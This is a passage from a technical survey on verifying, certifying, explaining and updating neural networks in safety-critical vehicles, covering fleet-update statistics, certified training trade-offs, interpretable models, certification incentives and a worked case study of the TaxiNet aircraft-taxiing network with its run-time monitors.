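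| Time between updates | Hours on each version (1,000 cars) | Lowest failure rate they could show | Cars needed to show one per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 168,000 | 17.9 per million hours | 17,900 |
| One month | 730,000 | 4.1 per million hours | 4,100 |
| 4.1 months | 3 million | 1 per million hours | 1,000 |
| One year | 8.8 million | 0.34 per million hours | 340 |

A bigger fleet accumulates hours faster, but it also exposes more people to a version whose failure rate nobody has established. Adding up the hours from successive versions is valid only if the manufacturer can show that the updates did not increase the failure rate, which is what it is trying to find out.

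Delaying an update can also lead to failures. Suppose 1,000 cars in service run software with a known fault that causes one failure per 100,000 hours. If the manufacturer tests the replacement on another 1,000 cars for 4.1 months, the cars in service will have about 30 failures in the meantime. But the test cars need only about 12 days without a failure to show that the replacement fails less often than once per 100,000 hours, and the cars in service would have about three failures in that time.

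There is therefore a good case for letting a manufacturer replace a version with a known fault on weaker evidence than it needed for the first approval. But a series of such updates could go on for years without meeting the original target. And if the manufacturer tries 12 updates in a year that are all exactly as bad as the old version, each has a 5 per cent chance of getting through the 12 days without a failure, and the chance that at least one does is 46 per cent.

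### Working out what an update affects

When conventional software changes, engineers use traceability records to find the affected requirements and tests, then repeat only those tests. This change impact analysis works much less well for a neural network, because retraining usually alters most of the weights and nobody can say which weights detect cables.

Comparing results case by case is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the old network missed the cable in 100 of 10,000 pictures and the retrained network misses it in 80. The retrained network may have fixed 80 of the old errors and made 60 new ones. If those 60 are all pictures of power lines in fog, the company has replaced one hazard with another, which the totals don't show.

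Engineers can sometimes reuse a proof if they can bound the difference between the two networks. Take the small network

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

for which y never exceeds 0.2 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The requirement was that it should not exceed 0.3, so there is 0.1 to spare. Suppose retraining changes the first 2 to 2.1. This adds at most 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the output, so y cannot exceed 0.26, and the requirement still holds without a new proof. If retraining changes the number to 2.3, the output may rise by up to 0.18 and the argument fails. In this case the requirement fails as well, since y reaches 0.38 at x = 0.6.

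This is useful after light retraining. When a company retrains a network from scratch, the new weights usually have little in common with the old ones, so engineers might as well run the verifier again. That takes minutes for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu.

In their October 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues propose to limit an update's effect on the rest of the system by giving each component a contract, which lists the conditions the component assumes and what it provides under them. For the cable detector, the contract might be that in daylight, with a clean lens, it reports any cable within 50 metres and estimates its own uncertainty. If engineers can show that a new detector meets the same contract, and that its outputs still have the same meaning for the route planner and the monitor, they need not verify the whole drone again.

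A run-time monitor already provides a simple version of this idea, since a proof about the monitor doesn't depend on which network it monitors. But an update still requires evidence that the new detector meets the contract. For a network that reads camera images, this means statistical testing, so the update arithmetic applies again, to the detector instead of the whole drone. Contracts reduce the work an update causes, but they don't make this testing, which is the hardest part, any easier. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how much work the approach would save.

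### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a plan for future changes together with the product. In the United States, Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed its guidance on them for devices with AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and install each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

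If aviation had such a scheme, the drone company's plan might allow it to retrain the detector every three months on new pictures of cables. The network's inputs and outputs would stay the same, and the company would install the new version only if it missed no more cables than the old one in any listed weather condition. The plan would not allow the company to start flying at night.

The regulator is then approving a test procedure without seeing the networks that will later pass it, so weaknesses in the procedure become more serious. One weakness is reusing the same test pictures. Suppose the company trains 20 networks that each truly miss 1 per cent of cables, and tests them on 10,000 pictures. If they fail on different pictures, the best of the 20 will typically appear to miss only about 0.8 per cent, by luck. A company that picks the best network this way every quarter could report steady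 progress even if its networks were not improving. The plan should require fresh test pictures for the final check.

A plan also covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. The company could include new types of cable, but an unforeseen fault may need a new type of sensor or a different network, and then the company has to apply again. Regulators could accept broader plans, but they would know less about what they were approving.

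The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in service, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider probably could not do this for open-ended learning, since it cannot list the weights that the system will arrive at. It could perhaps specify which parts may change and how far performance may move, but learning in operation would then be closer to tuning within limits. The provision doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves largely to their own sectors' rules.

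### Keeping the assurance case up to date

An assurance case written for the first approval becomes less accurate as the system and its surroundings change. In a November 2025 paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose "continuous assurance", in which the argument changes along with the system. During design, engineers record the assumptions behind each claim and the estimated cost of producing its evidence again. In operation, monitors check the assumptions and track a confidence score for each claim. If the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim is reopened until someone reviews it. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, taking into account cost and importance to safety.

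With the new cable detector, the claim that the monitor keeps the drone away from mapped walls would probably remain valid. The claim that the network misses at most 1 per cent of cables would be uncertain, as would nearly every other claim about the network. Sorting the claims would therefore save a lot of work on the rest of the drone but very little on the detector.

So far, the researchers have built only the design part, and only for the nuclear robot with its three fixed modes. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, their tool runs a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely events are in a model of the robot. The tool then rewrites the matching part of the assurance case, but the researchers still add the labels by hand. The monitors, the confidence scores, the tools for sorting claims after an update, and learned components are future work.

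The automatic rewriting prevents copying errors and outdated figures, but it could also make a weak argument look current. The tool creates one claim for each property on the list, so if an engineer deletes an inconvenient property, the next version of the assurance case will presumably look just as complete. A person still needs to check whether the listed properties are enough.

Operating data also have limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties cannot be monitored during operation because they depend on future behaviour or on facts the system cannot observe. The drone can record that its pictures are getting darker, but it cannot record that it missed a cable unless it hits the cable or a person later finds it in the video. A confidence score could therefore stay high while the network misses more and more cables. Data on rare failures also accumulate too slowly. Even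 a month without failures across 1,000 cars cannot show that the failure rate is below about four per million hours.

### The school-bus recall

In 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to update its software to fix a dangerous fault. Its cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop signs extended, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 such cases in a few months. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already installed new software in all of them by 17 November, so none had to go back to a workshop.

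Waymo needed to replace the old software, and US rules did not require it to get the new version approved first. But the update alone was not sufficient evidence that the fault had gone. The Austin district continued to report violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

Updating the software across a whole fleet can also spread a new fault. A change that makes cars more cautious around school buses could make them brake suddenly for parked ones. Waymo could limit this danger by trying an update on a few cars first, but it would learn more slowly whether the update worked. By the 3/n rule, showing that the cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If each car met one such bus a day, the whole fleet would reach that number in a day, while a trial with 50 cars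 would take two months.

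## How the four properties support and obstruct one another

Any two of the four properties can conflict, but one can also help the other. For example, when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, adaptability conflicted with verification because the company had to change its software before anyone could show that the change worked.

Some of these conflicts are matters of principle that better tools would not remove. Others come from the limits of current tools or from a shortage of time and money. A company can address the second kind by waiting for a better tool or paying for more tests, but in a conflict of principle it has to decide what to give up.

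| Pair | How one helps the other | How they conflict | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and certification | Tests and proofs give the authority something to judge | A company may test what the rules list and neglect what is likeliest to fail | Principle |
| Verification and explainability | A heat map can prompt a test that nobody had planned | An explanation that comes with a proof may be too long to read | Tools and principle |
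| Verification and adaptability | A proof about an adjustment rule covers every later setting | Retraining makes earlier test results lapse | Budget, or principle if learning never stops |
| Certification and explainability | A decision log helps the authority find gaps in its rules after an accident | A company can satisfy a rule that demands explanations with unfaithful ones | Tools |
| Certification and adaptability | A change plan approved in advance lets a company correct faults quickly | An improvement has to wait for the authority's review | Budget |
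| Explainability and adaptability | Comparing explanations before and after retraining can reveal a new dependence | Pilots who learned how the system decides may be wrong after an update | Principle |

The table leaves out performance, but several of the hardest conflicts are between one of the four properties and how well the system does its job.

### The accuracy cost of provable networks

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. For each training image, a program computes interval bounds on the network's outputs and adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within the bounds is correct. This usually makes the network less accurate, because interval bounds ignore cancellation.

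Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The two b terms cancel, so y = 2a. If each input can vary by 0.1 either way, y can vary by 0.2. But interval bounds assume that h₁ and h₂ can each vary by 0.2 independently, which gives 0.4 for y. Training that narrows the bounds therefore pushes the network away from weights that cancel, even though cancellation can stop irrelevant things, such as the overall brightness of a picture, from affecting the output.

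Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how restrictive this is for a two-layer network without activation functions. The bounds are exact only if all the routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For such a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, this means that in general only 19 of the 100 combined effects of an input on an output can have freely chosen signs. In experiments on ReLU networks, training with interval bounds made the bounds much tighter and the networks less accurate. The researchers also found that a network doesn't generally need very tight bounds to be robust, so some of the accuracy is lost only to make the robustness provable.

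The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which tests networks on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Standard accuracy is the share of these photographs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correct answers that a verifier proves would stay the same under any change to the photograph up to a set size. Adversarial training means training on images that a program has altered to cause mistakes. The figures below are for one widely used network design. Those for ordinary and adversarial training come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), and those for certified training from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

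| Training | Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Standard accuracy | Withstood attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 91.27% | – | – |
| Adversarial | 2 | 89.18% | 72.42% | About 0 |
| Certified | 2 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 78.95% | 42.48% | About 0 |
| Certified | 8 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For changes of up to two levels, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and certified training lowers it by another 10. For changes of up to eight levels, the drops are about 12 and 25 points. The adversarially trained networks also withstood more attacks than the certified ones. They may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds per image. A stronger attack might also succeed where the tested ones failed, whereas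 the certified figures hold against any attack within the limits.

Developers can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned an older method, SABR, and reached 81.96 per cent standard and 64.11 per cent certified accuracy for changes of up to two levels. They also warn that researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images, which makes published figures higher than they would be on new images.

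The classes themselves don't force this trade-off. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by more than 50 levels in at least one pixel. Changing the pixels of both images by up to eight levels cannot make them identical, so a classifier could exist that labels every image correctly and keeps the same label after such changes.

It is less clear whether interval bounds could ever prove that such a classifier is robust. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a theorem that networks suited to interval bounds can approximate essentially any continuous function, and another result that sets fundamental limits on what such bounds can certify. Tighter bounds do not easily solve the problem, because they tend to make training harder and the results worse.

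Progress has also been slow. By tuning the 2018 basic interval method better, Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35 per cent certified accuracy for eight-level changes, half a percentage point below the newest result in the table. SortNet, a network with a special architecture, reaches 40.39 per cent, which suggests that the usual architecture is part of the problem. The conflict therefore seems to come mostly from present tools, but it probably won't disappear soon.

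Verifying the best SABR networks took 1,585 hours of computing with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

Certified training seems a poor choice for the parcel drone's cable detector, because the company would have to accept more missed cables on every flight to get a proof about tiny changes in brightness. It makes more sense for a network with a few measured inputs, such as distance and speed, where a small range can cover the real sensor error.

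### Readable models and accuracy

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple models that people can read usually do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or the number of past faults on a cable. Many engineers expect a similar loss of performance when they use a readable model, but she calls it a myth that this loss is inevitable.

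Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In the end, the most accurate models were short and readable. Another example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. The longer model is also more exposed to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

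Later evidence mostly supports her for data in tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on more than 200 datasets and found that modern ones can be competitive in accuracy, though the best choice depends on the data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and others found no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but "almost always" one between accuracy and extreme brevity. This second trade-off is a conflict of principle, because a model with three rules can make only a few distinctions.

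Camera images are different, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. One approach is the concept bottleneck model, in which a network scores named concepts and a simple formula turns those scores into a decision. For the drone, the concepts might be "thin dark line", "pylon" and "crane". *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that its version still trails two kinds of conventional classifier by 3.45 and 2.44 per cent.

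That gap is small, but the same study found that such models can classify well even when their 512 "concepts" are random words, so the accuracy evidently doesn't depend on the concepts meaning anything. The likely reason is leakage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes as concept scores carrying information beyond the concepts themselves. For example, a score of 0.71 for "pylon" might indicate one class and 0.74 another.

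*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should improve a model that has no leakage. Three of the models did improve, but the accuracy of a fourth fell sharply because its final stage had relied on the exact values of the scores. Leakage is therefore avoidable, but comparing models' accuracy means little unless somebody has tested for it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that the chosen list of concepts limits what a model can achieve without leakage. For example, if "crane" is not on the list, the detector can use information about cranes only through leakage.

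*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) arranges concepts in a tree, so that a picture of a cat gets "animal" and "mammal" but not "vehicle". Its classifier found the right concepts more often than earlier classifiers did, with competitive accuracy.

Interpretability can also improve driving. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) extracted concepts from networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. By changing these concepts, they corrected some decisions and measurably improved the driving. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a more interpretable model committed fewer infractions in a simulator. Rudin saw the same benefit in New York, where understanding a model helped engineers improve it. But in Motzkus and Bernhard's work the complex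 network still does the driving, so their results are not evidence that a readable model could replace it.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) goes further and says the trade-off results from how models are designed, because a model can meet its mathematical conditions for interpretability and still represent complex functions. This is an argument against a conflict in principle, but it depends on accepting that those conditions define what people can understand. Either way, budget remains an obstacle, because *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that equally accurate readable models take a lot of specialist work to build.

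Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for the drone's decision to land, which depends on battery charge, wind and radio signal, and weakest for the cable detector. The company could use readable rules for landing and a network for detecting cables, but then a rule such as "stop if there is a cable within 50 metres" is only as understandable as how the network recognises cables.

### Explanations that come with a proof

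Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that give testable evidence from stories that merely rationalise an outcome. A verifier can produce the testable kind by finding a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take.

Suppose the drone decides to land when this score is at least 4:

score = 4 × battery + 2 × wind + 2 × link + darkness

Each input runs from 0 (no problem) to 1 (severe). On one flight the battery is almost empty, the wind is strong, the radio link is lost and it is night, so all four inputs are 1 and the score is 9. The verifier goes through the inputs one at a time, letting each take any value from 0 to 1. If the drone would still always land, that input stays free to vary. Otherwise, the verifier sets it back to 1.

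| Input released | Inputs still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Wind, link, darkness | 5 | Not needed |
| Wind | Link, darkness | 3 | Needed |
| Link | Wind, darkness | 3 | Needed |
| Darkness | Wind, link | 4 | Not needed |

The explanation is that strong wind and a lost link are together enough to make the drone land, whatever the battery level and the light. Neither is enough alone. If the verifier had released darkness, link and wind before the battery, it would have found that an empty battery is enough by itself, which is an equally correct but shorter explanation. The procedure always finds a set of conditions from which none can be removed, but not necessarily the smallest such set.

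To be sure of finding the smallest set, the verifier may have to try every combination of inputs. There are 16 here, and there would be more than a million with 20 inputs. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under standard assumptions, finding the smallest set for a neural network is harder than verifying a single property, which is NP-complete. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable.

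Releasing inputs one at a time takes less computation, but each release needs a separate proof. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit needs 784 proofs, which take 13 minutes at one second each. A greyscale photo of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 proofs, which take almost six days at ten seconds each. If a proof takes too long, the verifier can stop and keep that pixel fixed, which preserves the guarantee but makes the explanation longer.

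Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett built a tool of this kind, VeriX, in 2023. It first releases the pixels that seem to matter least, which tends to give shorter explanations. Even so, explanations for small digit-recognition networks typically took minutes to produce and contained well over a hundred pixels. Rudin cites the common estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Grouping pixels into patches requires fewer proofs and shortens the list, though a patch may include pixels that don't matter.

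Better tools would cut the computing time, but they cannot always shorten the explanation. If the pixels outside the explanation can take any value, they could show a different object, so the verifier has to keep most of the picture fixed. VeriX avoids this by letting those pixels change only slightly. But if the network is robust to slight changes in every pixel, no pixel needs to stay fixed and the explanation is empty. A developer who proves that a network is robust therefore loses this kind of explanation for changes of the same size.

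Another option is to accept an explanation that is guaranteed to hold for, say, 95 per cent of the possible values of the other inputs. It is usually shorter, but somebody has to choose how likely each value is, and the remaining 5 per cent may include the case that matters.

### Explanations, attackers and deadlines

A thief could also use the drone's explanation to steal parcels. It shows that jamming the radio on a windy day will work, and the guarantee shows that this holds at any battery level and in any light, so the thief doesn't have to experiment.

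Detailed explanations can give away the whole model. If the drone reported how much its score responds to each input, a single report would reveal the weights 4, 2, 2 and 1. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) proved that someone who can request such reports for input values of their choice can reconstruct a two-layer ReLU neural network. The number of requests they need doesn't grow with the number of inputs the network takes.

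Explaining the drone's behaviour inherently conflicts with protecting it from theft, because a correct explanation is as informative to a thief as to an investigator. The company can control who receives the explanation, for instance by keeping detailed reasons in an encrypted log for investigators and telling the public only that the drone landed because of a fault. But secrecy is weak protection, since a patient thief can still learn the rule by jamming drones and watching. The explanation should prompt the company to fix the rule, perhaps by making a drone with a good battery fly home when it loses its link.

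An explanation can also arrive too late for a supervisor to act on it. A drone flying at 15 m/s towards a cable 50 metres away will reach it in 3.3 seconds, but a supervisor who reads four words a second needs five seconds to read a 20-word explanation. Computing the explanation may take even longer. If a method such as LIME runs the network 1,000 times at ten milliseconds each, it takes ten seconds, in which the drone would travel 150 metres. An outline around the cable, which the detector produces anyway, can reach the supervisor in time.

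Explanation software also competes with other programs for the vehicle's processors, as security measures already do. In *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) note that encrypting messages inside a car takes processor time and can make safety-critical tasks miss their deadlines. They describe SEDAN, a scheme that adjusts the encryption to the importance of each message. In tests with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, it met every critical deadline. Similar scheduling could presumably leave enough processor time to record the reasons for decisions, and a faster processor would also help, so this conflict comes mainly from limited computing resources.

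### What certification rewards

Customers cannot see most safety work, so a company that skips it can charge less. Certification removes some of this advantage by keeping products that lack evidence of safety off the market. It also favors designs that are easy to assess, such as a drone with a simple monitor, and those are often safer.

A certification authority can't observe safety directly, only evidence of it. Once the criteria are fixed, a company gains more from meeting them than from reducing a danger they leave out. If the rules require test pictures in rain, fog and snow, a company with money for 10,000 more pictures will probably collect those, even if its engineers are more worried about cranes, which the rules don't mention. A rule requiring a "concept layer" for explainability could have a similar effect, because a model whose concepts are random words would satisfy it.

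The criteria can also influence the design. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the 737 MAX without simulator training. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. A rule meant to identify when pilots needed more training therefore gave Boeing a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Two Boeing pilots knew that MCAS could operate in a much wider range of conditions than the FAA group that set training requirements believed, but they didn't tell the group. The manuals for airline pilots didn't mention MCAS.

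A company whose neural network cannot meet the requirements for automatic control might similarly be tempted to present its output as advice to the pilot, which requires less evidence. If pilots come to follow the advice without checking it, the network is in effect controlling the aircraft with only the evidence required for a less critical use.

Better rules can reduce this problem but not remove it, because any criterion a company knows in advance will affect what it works on. The authority can keep some test pictures secret so that nobody can tune a network to them. It can also require companies to report faults after approval and to investigate dangers that the rules don't cover. But these measures make approval less predictable.

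### Total scores and minimum standards

Since the four properties can conflict, a buyer or authority may want to balance them by giving each a score and adding the scores up. Suppose an assessor rates two drones out of 100, with invented figures:

| | Verification | Readiness for certification | Explainability | Adaptability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 20 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 300 |
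| Drone B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 280 |

Drone A has the higher total, but it scores only 20 for verification because nobody has tested it in rain, when its camera detects almost nothing. Its clear explanations don't stop it from hitting a building. Giving verification double weight would put drone B ahead by 350 to 320, but a third drone with 40 for verification and 100 for everything else would then beat both with 380. Any sum with fixed weights lets high enough scores on some properties make up for a low score on another.

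A minimum of 60 for each property would exclude drone A and the third drone, whatever their other scores. Research on certified training has moved towards minimums of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues note that some earlier work tuned networks to maximise the sum of standard and certified accuracy. For two-level changes, they instead required at least 60 per cent standard and 40 per cent certified accuracy. They then reported every qualifying network that no other network beat on both measures. They set these minimums to save computing time, but the procedure would also suit a safety decision. The graded levels that Máté and colleagues set for a robot vacuum cleaner likewise let people compare products one characteristic at a time.

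Minimum scores also have drawbacks. Somebody has to choose them, and a drone that scores 59 is hardly worse than one that scores 60, especially if the measurement is uncertain by five points. Companies have little reason to improve a system once it has passed. The right minimum also depends on the use. If no one supervises a drone in flight, it doesn't need to provide explanations during the flight, but investigators still need a good log.

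Minimum standards for single components can also exclude a safe system. A cable detector that misses too many cables may be acceptable if other parts compensate for it, as when the drone flies only where an accurate map shows every cable and a verified monitor enforces the map. The assessor should therefore set the minimum standard for the drone's collision rate, and accept a weak component only if the company can show what prevents its failures from causing harm.

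## One system followed through: a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups used different methods to test TaxiNet or other networks built for the same task. TaxiNet is a research demonstration, not a certified product, but the example shows how separate kinds of evidence fit into one argument and where they fail to fit.

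### The task and the controller

A camera on the aircraft's right wing takes pictures of the runway ahead. From each picture the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller converts these estimates into a steering angle. One published version uses the rule

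steering = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

with angles in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing straight along the runway therefore steers 3.7 degrees to the left.

If the network always estimates the aircraft's position as 1.5 metres too far left, the aircraft settles 1.5 metres to the right of the centreline, because the rule gives a steering angle of zero only there. A constant heading error of 2.5 degrees has the same effect. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so either error alone would put the aircraft at that limit. Errors that change direction from one picture to the next do less harm because they partly cancel.

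Even a perfect TaxiNet could not guide an aircraft to a gate by itself. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet's outputs are relative to the centreline and don't give the aircraft's position on the airport. In November 2026, the paper still called autonomous taxiing an unsolved challenge.

### The search for failures in simulation

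Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing initially did not tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

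In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft passed this test 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent of the time. Some runs started at angles of up to 30 degrees, so these rates do not apply to ordinary taxiing.

The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, surprisingly, since the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Like erasing the pylons from the drone's pictures, this test gives strong evidence that the shadow was the cause.

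They then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

### A proof about generated pictures

Simulated runs cannot cover every picture. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead proved a result for a whole set of pictures, using a much smaller network than Boeing's. Their network took a grey picture of 8 by 16 pixels (128 numbers), while Boeing's took 360 by 200 pixels in three colours (216,000 numbers).

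A generator trained on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway produces a picture from four numbers. Two are the cross-track error and the heading error, and the other two represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The verifier then has only a few inputs to handle, as in the road-scene problems from VNN-COMP.

The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over every picture the generator could produce, then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The method could not guarantee safety when the aircraft starts near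 the edge and points outwards.

The proof's value depends on how accurately the generator reproduces the pictures the network would receive. To check this, the researchers measured how far each training picture was from the closest picture the generator could produce. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle, which a network might use to estimate heading. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after their first verification results revealed faulty pictures at the extremes. Removing faulty pictures is reasonable, but they therefore settled the scope of the proof partly after seeing results. They left other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof does not cover conditions such as afternoon shadows.

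Better generators now exist. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained an image model that takes physical quantities as its extra inputs. On taxiing pictures it scored 0.904 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.849 for the 2021 generator, which is almost the same size. They did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new model. They also used simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera.

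### How misreadings add up

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling pictures altogether. They ran a 24-layer TaxiNet network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. For heading, the results were:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
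|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They put these rates, and similar ones for position, into a simple model of the controller and aircraft with five positions and three headings. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would eventually go more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees.

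Two steps of the model can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight should keep going straight, but with these error rates it does so only 61 per cent of the time. It turns right 27 per cent of the time and left 12 per cent. After an unnecessary right turn, there is a 3.7 per cent chance that the controller turns it right again, past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this happening in two decisions is

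0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 1 per cent

The researchers also added a run-time guard, a set of rules that detect neuron values associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several consecutive failures it goes to a safe state. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Using the error rates for those images lowers the two-step probability to about 0.4 per cent. The model can show whether a change helps, but it is too coarse to give the failure rate of a real aircraft.

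Its most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent, which Pai's calculation for No Entry signs also assumes. A lasting shadow could make the network repeat a misreading, or make the guard reject one picture after another. The network's average heading error was 7.9 degrees. If an error of that size persisted, the steering rule quoted earlier would hold the aircraft 4.7 metres off centre.

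The analysis also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. An attacker could break these assumptions. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which proposes a safety filter against such attacks, gives a simulated example in which tiny changes to the camera images make a taxiing aircraft without the filter violate its safety limit.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated margins of error only for confusions that occurred in their data. No left heading was read as right in 2,101 images, but the rate of that error may not be zero. By the 3/n rule, it is probably below about one in 700. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, improve on this by giving every error rate a range. Their monitor blocks a command unless the command is likely enough to be safe for all rates in the range, though the version with a full guarantee is too slow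 for their largest models.

### Monitors and a running estimate of confidence

Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace assumed that the network would sometimes fail and built a run-time monitor around it. The monitor has three ways of estimating the cross-track error without the network. It uses satellite navigation by default. If that is missing or less accurate, it uses a conventional program that searches camera images for the centreline, and if both are unavailable, it uses inertial sensors. A contingency manager then lets the aircraft continue, slows it down or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve. The team generated both the contingency manager and the program that chooses between monitors from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

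The team tested the arrangement with two deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the other was trained only on afternoon pictures and had to taxi it at noon. The monitor intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism works, but two demonstrations are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

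If the satellite monitor is accurate enough to overrule the camera, satellite navigation could presumably steer the aircraft without the network. The network is most useful when satellite navigation fails, but then the main check is the conventional vision program, which depends on the same runway markings as the network. Inertial sensors don't depend on the markings, but their errors grow quickly. An error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20.

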